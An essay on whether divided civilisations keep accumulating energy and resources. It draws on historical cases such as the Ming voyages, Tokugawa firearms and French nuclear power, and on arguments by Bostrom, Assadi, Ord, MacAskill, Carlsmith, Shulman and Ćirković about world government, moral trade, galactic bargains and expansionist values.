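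The Ming court did not stop seeking resources when it ended the voyages. The fleets had mostly carried gifts and collected tribute, and probably used more resources than they brought in. Private merchants kept trading overseas, often illegally, until the court legalised much of their trade in 1567. Morris estimates that energy capture per person in the Chinese core rose by about 9% between 1400 and 1600.

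Japan's retreat from firearms is the most famous case, but later historians, among them David Howell, have shown that it is largely a myth. Noel Perrin's *Giving Up the Gun* (1979) described how the country used guns on a huge scale in the sixteenth century and then went back to the sword. In fact, lords kept guns in their armouries, and villagers kept a great many to protect their crops from boar and deer. Japan mainly gave up the effort to make more and better weapons. This restraint served the Tokugawa rulers, who had won the civil wars by 1615 and had no enemy to use such weapons on, but did have defeated lords to keep weak. It ended after Perry's steamships arrived in 1853.

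Limits on civil nuclear power are a modern example. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi notes that many countries restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, although it is generally safer. He argues that these countries could become more competitive by relaxing the limits. He grants that the example is controversial, since whether a country loses by avoiding nuclear power depends on its alternatives.

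Majorities made some of these decisions, and a few of the majorities were tiny. In 1978 Austrians voted by 50.5% to 49.5% against starting up a completed reactor, and it never ran. In Germany, a coalition of Social Democrats and Greens agreed to phase out nuclear power, and a government of Christian Democrats and Free Democrats postponed the closures in 2010. After the Fukushima accident the following year, the same government reversed that decision with support from most parties. When Russia cut gas supplies in 2022, Germany kept its last three reactors open for only a few extra months, while Belgium decided to run two reactors for ten more years.

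Falling birth rates are different because no government or faction chose them worldwide. On average, women had about five children in the 1960s and now have slightly more than two. China enforced limits on births for decades, but fertility has also fallen in countries that never did so and in countries that pay people to have children. Almost any state could use more workers and soldiers, but this has little effect on birth rates because parents make the decision for other reasons, such as the price of housing and what they want to do with their lives. Governments that fear decline have so far persuaded few parents to have larger families.

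### A global superorganism

Nate Hagens, a writer on energy and economics, explains the growth of energy use differently. In *Economics for the Future* (2020), he describes the world economy as a "superorganism" that seeks energy although nobody directs it. Individuals, firms and countries each try to get a financial surplus, and because producing things takes energy, together they use increasing amounts of it. Hagens calls the superorganism mindless, so he is not claiming that it reasons about means and ends.

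The atmospheric physicist Timothy Garrett has proposed a formula that seems to support this picture. He adds up all the goods and services the world has ever produced, adjusted for inflation, and calls the total its wealth, $W$. He finds that the world's current rate of energy use, $E$, has stayed in nearly constant proportion to it:

$$E=\lambda W.$$

In a 2020 paper, Garrett and two colleagues put $\lambda$ at about 5.9 gigawatts per trillion dollars, at 2010 prices. If the world produces 80 trillion dollars' worth of goods and services in a year, energy use should therefore rise by about 470 gigawatts, or 2.6%. If $\lambda$ is fixed, energy use cannot fall while people produce anything.

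Danny Cullenward and colleagues disputed in 2011 that such a constant can support forecasts of energy use. One reason for doubt is that a cumulative total changes slowly, so its ratio to anything that grows at a similar rate will look almost constant for decades, whether or not one causes the other. Garrett's definition of wealth is also odd, because a loaf eaten in 1800 counts as much as a bridge that is still standing. And the formula fails over short periods. The world produced nearly as much in 2020 as in 2019, so the formula implies that energy use should have risen by more than 2%, but it fell by about 4%. Garrett could reply that the pandemic was a brief disturbance, since energy use soon recovered.

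The formula does not work for individual countries either. Britain has kept producing since 2000 but now uses much less energy, partly because it imports goods made abroad. Because of such trade, Garrett applies his formula only to the world as a whole.

Even a perfect formula would not make the world economy an as-if agent. Hagens's superorganism resembles Dawkins's forest, where the total grows because each tree competes with its neighbours. Calling it energy-seeking adds little to the observation that energy use has grown, and it leads to some wrong predictions, such as that no society would leave a finished reactor switched off. Hagens's description is more useful as a warning that people can increase energy use together without anyone deciding that they should.

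### Blocked routes and useless stocks

States provide better evidence of purpose. One sign of wanting something as a means is finding another route when the first is blocked. The oil crisis of 1973 tested many governments on this at once, when Arab producers cut their exports and the price of oil roughly quadrupled. France, which had little domestic fuel, began building many nuclear power stations in 1974, and by the late 1980s they generated about 70% of its electricity. Denmark switched its power stations from oil to coal and decided against nuclear power. The United States began to store oil in underground salt caverns.

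Consumers also reacted, for example by buying smaller cars, but they only had to notice the price. The French programme required planning for benefits many years away, and it survived a change of power from right to left in 1981. France therefore fits the description of a state that pursues energy for purposes its parties disagree about. Engineers and the state electricity company also gained from the programme, so their interests may partly explain why it lasted.

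The other sign is that an agent stops gathering a resource once it is no longer useful. American military spending fell from more than a third of national output in 1945 to about 4% in 1948, after the United States had defeated its enemies. It rose again with the Korean War. Between the mid-1980s and 2000, as the Soviet Union weakened and then dissolved, it fell from about 6% to about 3%. This is roughly what we would expect if the country wanted armed force mainly as a means to other ends, although its military in 2000 was still far stronger than that of any possible enemy.

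Smaller programmes often fail this test. In 1954 Congress began to subsidise wool, partly because the army needed it for uniforms. The government removed wool from its list of strategic materials in 1960, but the payments continued into the 1990s. Sheep farmers had a strong interest in keeping them, and each taxpayer lost too little to object. Someone who modelled the United States as a single agent would have correctly predicted the demobilisation of 1945, but would have wrongly expected the wool payments to end once wool was no longer strategic.

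## What a divided civilisation would do without rivals

Many of the societies described so far, such as Japan after Perry's visit, gathered resources or weapons because a stronger state might otherwise have overrun them. If one government ruled the whole world, or if states stopped threatening each other, this reason to accumulate would disappear, but people would still disagree about what to do with their resources.

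### Technology that nobody has to plan

Technology might keep accumulating even in a divided civilisation without rivals. In *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom (2009) proposed a *technological completion conjecture*: if scientific and technological work does not effectively cease, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. Bostrom's definition of technology includes language, double-entry bookkeeping and rules for running meetings, so better ways of settling disputes between factions would count too.

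Humanity can develop a capability without being one agent with one research plan. If nobody pays for one line of research, people may reach the same capability by another route, or general progress may make the neglected route so easy that a tiny effort is enough. Division can also help, because one faction may develop what the others ignore. Suppose each faction independently has a 5% chance per century of developing some technology. After a thousand years, a single faction would have a 60% chance of still lacking it, while the chance that ten factions all lacked it would be 0.6%.

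The calculation assumes that no faction can stop the others. Bostrom accepts that the conjecture would be false if people could develop an important technology but never did, which might happen if a government could enforce a worldwide ban. It would also be false if some possible technology were too difficult to develop however long people tried. The proviso could also fail, for example if a civil war ended research for good.

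Even if the conjecture is true, it predicts only what people will be able to do. A civilisation could know how to mine asteroids and choose not to. The conjecture also gives no evidence of a collective purpose, because technology could accumulate in this way even if every inventor were working on a private problem.

### Reasons for a world government to hold back

A singleton has one highest authority and no serious rivals, but the people under that authority may still want different things. A world government could be a singleton even if its parliament contained the Blue, Red and Yellow parties. Internal division affects all five of Bostrom's reasons why a singleton might leave a technology undeveloped:

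- *It has no use for the technology.* In a divided society, one faction may have a use for it when the others do not, and would then have to pay for it alone or win their support.
- *The technology is too expensive,* or the singleton cares too little about the future to invest. A government whose members differ in patience may also keep planning to invest without ever doing so.
- *A final value rules it out.* If only some members hold that value, the decision depends on whether they have a veto.
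- *It would threaten internal stability.* Factions that disagree deeply have more reason to rebel. A world government might also avoid weapons that would make its own collapse more destructive.
- *The singleton has made a binding promise.* Factions might have demanded such a promise before they agreed to join a world government.

The danger to stability is probably the most important of these for a divided society. Suppose a world government controls 100 units of resources and has a 5% chance of breaking up in a war that would destroy nine-tenths of its resources. A new technology would add 20 units but raise the risk of war to 25%. The government can expect 95.5 units without the technology and 93 with it, so it does better to refuse, although every faction could use the extra 20. If the factions agreed enough to keep the risk at 5%, the government could expect 114.6 units with the technology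 and would accept.

Technology for settling other stars could be of this kind. Even the nearest is more than four light years away, so the government would wait over eight years for an answer to any order it sent there. The settlers might become rivals to a government that no longer has any on Earth.

Rulers could also limit growth to protect their position. Assadi quotes the economist Bryan Caplan, who imagined a totalitarian world government that stagnates on purpose. Its elite would find it easier to avoid all change than to work out which changes threaten the regime, and with no rival states, it could stagnate without falling behind. This fits Lenski's view that rulers who monopolise power put preserving the political order ahead of production. Ending competition between states could therefore make a society accumulate less, even if its members still wanted more.

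### A future that almost nobody chose

If no world government forms, competition may keep shaping what people do. Assadi defines an *evolutionary future* as one in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen. A compromise that leaves every faction partly dissatisfied doesn't count, because the factions chose it. An evolutionary future needn't be bad.

One of his hypothetical examples is a civilisation that spreads through space without coordination. Settlers who use resources for anything besides reproducing and claiming more space gradually lose out to those who do not. The civilisation would end up with enormous resources, but the goals that led people to launch the first ships might have disappeared.

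Assadi describes three conditions that could each prevent an evolutionary future:

- *World government.* It could ban practices that give an advantage but that people do not want. This only makes a choice possible, since the government could still choose badly or collapse.
- *Strong multilateral coordination.* Separate groups could limit competition by agreement. In the 1970s, fishers in Alanya, Turkey, limited the number of licences, divided the sea into numbered spots and drew lots for them. Each fisher moved one spot along every day, and the fishers enforced the rules themselves.
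- *Strong defensive advantage.* If groups can easily defend themselves, they can live as they like without falling to more competitive neighbours. The sea once protected hunter-gatherers on the Andaman Islands in this way. In tens of billions of years, the expansion of the universe will separate groups of galaxies so completely that none can affect another.

He then argues that if none of these conditions holds, people cannot avoid an evolutionary future. If $W$, $C$ and $D$ stand for world government, coordination and defensive advantage, this gives a lower limit on its probability:

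$$P(E)\ge P(\text{no }W)\times P(\text{no }C\mid\text{no }W)\times P(\text{no }D\mid\text{no }W,\text{no }C).$$

Someone who puts the three probabilities at 60%, 50% and 50% should think an evolutionary future at least 15% likely, provided humanity avoids extinction and stays in control of its machines. Assadi wants to show that people can dismiss such a future only if they are very confident that at least one of the conditions will hold. He does not defend particular numbers.

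In his abstract, Assadi says only that it is difficult to see how people could avoid an evolutionary future if none of the conditions holds. Later he treats this as a deduction, but it doesn't strictly follow. Competition might be too weak or too slow to overcome people's choices, as when conquest is rare and domestic politics changes societies faster than war does. It might also favour what most people would have chosen anyway. Moderate coordination and a moderate defensive advantage might be enough together, although neither would be alone.

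Assadi thinks today's weak competition may be unusual, because incomes are far above subsistence and technology changes too fast for selection to favour any one set of institutions for long. If growth eventually reaches physical limits, populations may grow until people have little to spare, and selection would have more time to work. This makes strong competition plausible in the very long run, but not certain.

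The formula therefore needs another factor, the probability of an evolutionary future if all three conditions fail. If this is 60%, the 15% in the example becomes 9%. One could avoid the extra factor by defining the conditions broadly enough to cover anything that lets people resist competition. The deduction would then be valid, but the probability of each condition would be much harder to estimate.

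### Trading across moral disagreements

Factions can coordinate without agreeing about what is good. *Moral Trade* (Ord, 2015) describes exchanges that are possible because people have different moral views. In one example, Victoria wants to reduce the suffering of farm animals, and Paul wants to reduce poverty. Paul becomes a vegetarian in return for Victoria giving 1% of her income to fight poverty, and both think the exchange makes the world better.

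People with opposed goals can still gain from trade. Rebecca plans to give $1,000 to a campaign against gun control, and Christopher plans to give $1,000 to a campaign for it. These donations would roughly cancel out, so they agree to give the $2,000 to Oxfam, a charity they both support. Suppose each believes that their own side's campaign is twice as effective as the other. Each then expects the two campaign donations to have the same effect as giving $500 to their own side and nothing to the other. The deal is still worthwhile if each thinks a dollar for Oxfam is worth more than a quarter of a dollar for their own campaign.

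The same reasoning applies to the factions that pay for border guards and guides, which gained nothing from growth when they shared it equally. If both also want a hospital, they can agree to spend the new resources on it, which gives them both a reason to want growth.

Ord thinks the main practical obstacle is a lack of trust. Victoria has to know that Paul is keeping to his diet, which she could check or he could guarantee with a deposit. She also has to know that he would not have become a vegetarian anyway, which no receipt can prove. Politicians often trade votes, but moral trade is otherwise rare. In 2012 a website offered to match donations from Republicans and Democrats and send the money to charities instead, but it closed before any trades were made, presumably because of unresolved legal questions.

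### A bargain over new galaxies

In Forethought's essay *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse point out that people with very different moral views agree today on the value of health, wealth and freedom partly because these are useful for so many purposes. They expect this agreement to break down as people come to have plenty of such means and turn to their final goals. Agreement about resources may therefore be strongest while resources are scarce.

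But groups with different final goals can also trade. In their example, most people want a good society of a familiar kind, while a minority wants as much total happiness as possible. The majority could have the Milky Way and the minority all the other galaxies within reach, which would give both groups almost everything they wanted.

A calculation shows how such a division can decide whether a society expands at all. Suppose people can reach 100 galaxies, including their own, and there are two equally powerful factions. The home faction values the whole home galaxy at 90 and the other 99 together at 10. The expanding faction values every galaxy at 1. Either faction can block expansion, in which case they share the home galaxy equally. (The numbers are invented.)

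| Outcome | Value to the home faction | Value to the expanding faction |
|---|---|---|
| No expansion | 45 | 0.5 |
| Expansion, every galaxy shared equally | 50 | 50 |
| Home galaxy to the home faction, the rest to the expanding faction | 90 | 99 |

Both factions gain from expansion, and both gain most if they divide the galaxies according to what they value. Now suppose the home faction loses 0.2 for every galaxy the other faction uses, because it dislikes what that faction does with its resources. The value to the home faction is then 44.9 without expansion, 40 with an equal share of everything, and 70.2 if it gets the whole home galaxy. It would therefore block expansion if everything were shared equally, but agree to it if it got the whole home galaxy.

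The home faction minds its rival's use of a distant galaxy about twice as much as it would enjoy having that galaxy itself. By the earlier rule about shares and harm, it should demand more than two-thirds of the new resources. Here it agrees to take none of them because the expanding faction gives it the other half of the home galaxy in return. If the harm were greater than about 0.46 per galaxy, the home faction would prefer the status quo to this bargain.

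Factions gain much less from bargaining when both want as many galaxies as possible. An additional galaxy is then worth as much to one side as to the other, so neither can give up something that the other values more. MacAskill and Moorhouse think that some factions could still share. If one values bliss and the other wisdom, they might create people who are both blissful and wise. But two factions that care about worshipping different gods may find less to trade with each other than either would with a faction that cares about the environment.

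### Promises and threats

The bargain over the galaxies leaves one faction with 99 times as many galaxies as the other. The larger faction could later take the home galaxy too. Assadi describes the same problem in disputes between countries. If both sides agree that one has a 60% chance of winning a war, they could give that side 60% of the disputed territory instead of fighting. But the weaker side may refuse, because the stronger side could use its gains to demand more.

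Deposits that a faction would lose if it broke its promise might help, as long as someone could keep them out of its reach. An easily defended home galaxy would also help. MacAskill and Moorhouse think superintelligent AI could make contracts unbreakable. Assadi thinks it is too early to be confident that technology will favour honesty over deception. He cites a 2015 programming contest in which entrants had to write warhead inspection software that looked trustworthy but gave false results. The winning program could accept an object with very little nuclear material as a real warhead, which would let a country get credit for dismantling weapons it had kept.

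The ability to make firm promises also makes threats more credible. Suppose the expanding faction threatens to fill its 99 galaxies with something that the home faction values at −1 per galaxy. If it carried out the threat, the home faction would be left with 90 − 99 = −9, so the home faction would do better to hand over its whole galaxy and end up with 0. The expanding faction doesn't have to care about the thing it threatens to create, and may choose it only because the home faction hates it.

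MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that threats could destroy much of the value of a future in which trade otherwise succeeds. If even a few threats were carried out, they could do great harm if bad outcomes matter more than good ones or take fewer resources to produce. A legal system that reliably prevented such threats would help, but the factions might not all agree to it. A civilisation could therefore keep gathering resources while its factions used some of them on things none of them wanted for their own sake.

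### Whether other goals can keep up with expansion

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith asked in 2025 whether good values can compete with values that favour power. He separates two problems that people often confuse. In an arms race, every side may prefer a world with fewer weapons, so they could all gain from an agreement. But a faction that wants expansion for its own sake has no reason to slow down. Carlsmith calls such values "locust-like", though he regrets that the term makes them sound like pests.

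Instrumental convergence suggests that other factions could keep up with the pure expanders. A faction that wants observatories and one that wants opera houses can both gather as much as possible first, as the expanders do, and build later. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, named a version of this idea the *strategy-stealing assumption*. If it is true, a faction's final goals make no difference to how many resources it can get.

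Carl Shulman argued in 2012 that having goals other than spreading quickly would be a tiny disadvantage. He compared "Locusts", who only want to spread quickly, with "Eudaimonians", who want to fill the universe with happy lives. Both would send out self-replicating probes, but the Eudaimonians' probes would also carry instructions for what to do after settling. These would take up very little of the memory that a probe needs anyway. In Shulman's illustration, the extra instructions slow the journey by one part in a trillion, so when the Locusts had travelled ten billion light years, the Eudaimonians would be a hundredth of a light year behind.

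If the probes could keep spreading forever, even this difference would matter, because the faster probes would eventually surround the slower ones. But the expansion of the universe puts most galaxies permanently out of reach, so the spreading has to end. Shulman also thinks that probes could keep their goals from evolving as living things do by comparing many copies of their instructions and correcting errors.

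Carlsmith's main objection is that pure expanders might burn up nearly everything in a galaxy to reach the next one slightly sooner, which anyone who wanted to use the galaxy would be reluctant to do. Other values may also put a faction at a disadvantage, for example if it refuses to lie or steal, or has to protect vulnerable people while it competes. Shulman's answer to the problem of waste is that the Eudaimonians could also burn resources for as long as this won them more territory, and stop as the unclaimed galaxies ran out.

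The economist Robin Hanson replied that this plan requires a lot of foresight and self-control. It would be especially hard for a group whose members differ in patience, since some would want to start using the resources long before the race ended. Shulman thinks it would be easier to program self-control into a probe than to find a person that patient, but the factions would still have to agree on the program before launch.

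Jim Buhler's *grabby values selection thesis* is that some values lead to more expansion than others, so we should expect the most powerful civilisations to hold the values that favour expansion. Buhler distinguishes selection between civilisations from selection among a civilisation's members. Without rivals, only selection among members remains, and it would stop if the civilisation fixed its values early. Buhler considers the basic thesis almost trivially true but is unsure how strong the effect is.

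The disagreement between Buhler and Shulman is therefore mostly about a number. If pure expanders multiply faster than everyone else by a fraction $s$ per generation, the ratio of their numbers to the rest grows after $t$ generations by a factor of

$$(1+s)^t.$$

Suppose they start as 1% of the population. With an advantage of 1% per generation, they would become half of it after about 460 generations. With an advantage of one part in a trillion, they would need more than four trillion generations. These figures assume that both groups can keep multiplying steadily, which the speed of light would eventually prevent. Nobody knows how large the advantage would be, because it depends on future engineering and on whether settled galaxies are easy to defend.

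Pure expanders, such as Shulman's Locusts, want resources as a final goal, so their success would not support instrumental convergence. Shulman's Eudaimonians want resources as a means, but an observer might be unable to tell them from Locusts until the reachable galaxies ran out. The Eudaimonians would then stop expanding and start using what they had.

Carlsmith concludes that the best futures probably require people to restrain this kind of competition, though the control this would require frightens him. A government strong enough to stop anyone from becoming a pure expander could also stop people from trying other new ways of life.

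### Staying at home

The astronomer Ćirković (2008), in *Against the Empire*, doubts that advanced civilisations would expand much at all. He contrasts an "empire-state", which keeps spreading among the stars, with a "city-state", which stays small and makes better use of what it has. He thinks the city-state is more likely for three main reasons:

- *Motives.* People have spread across the Earth partly because evolution favoured those who had many children and filled new territory. If people eventually become digital minds, these biological motives may disappear.
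- *Efficiency.* Signals take time to cross space, so a civilisation that spreads too far cannot work as one efficient computer.
- *Local energy.* Fusion in stars converts less than 1% of their mass into usable energy. The gravity of a dead star could provide at least ten times as much, so an efficient civilisation could stay near home for an extremely long time.

*Galactic Gradients, Postbiological Evolution and the Apparent Failure of SETI*, which presented the city-state model earlier, adds that colonial expansion has been the exception in human history. It counts no more than about two dozen imperial powers, compared with countless city-states in places such as ancient Greece, medieval Italy and Mayan Mexico.

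The argument about motives is the weakest of these. Even if people lost every biological urge to spread, they could still want more resources as a means to something else, like Bostrom's agent that harvests the cosmos to benefit its home planet. The argument about efficiency is better, because a computer four light years away is of little use to anyone who needs an answer today. But this argument is weaker for projects that can run separately, such as creating more happy lives. Ćirković also allows a city-state to bring resources home from nearby planetary systems, so a civilisation could stay compact and still accumulate a great deal.

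The count of city-states has a different weakness, since many of them ended up inside empires. The number of societies that expand is a poor measure of how much they control. *Homogeneous cosmology with aggressively expanding civilizations* (2014) makes the same argument about advanced civilisations. It accepts that most of them might choose to stay at home, and its own model requires aggressive expansion to be rare. But the few that did expand would end up with nearly all the resources. If 999 civilisations each kept to one planetary system and another settled a million, that one would hold 99.9% of the settled systems.

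The same reply applies to factions within one civilisation. Suppose 99% of its members want to improve life at home and 1% want to leave. If nobody stops them, the 1% could expand and eventually control most of the civilisation's resources. The majority could prevent this with a worldwide ban, but would have to enforce it for as long as anyone still wanted to leave.
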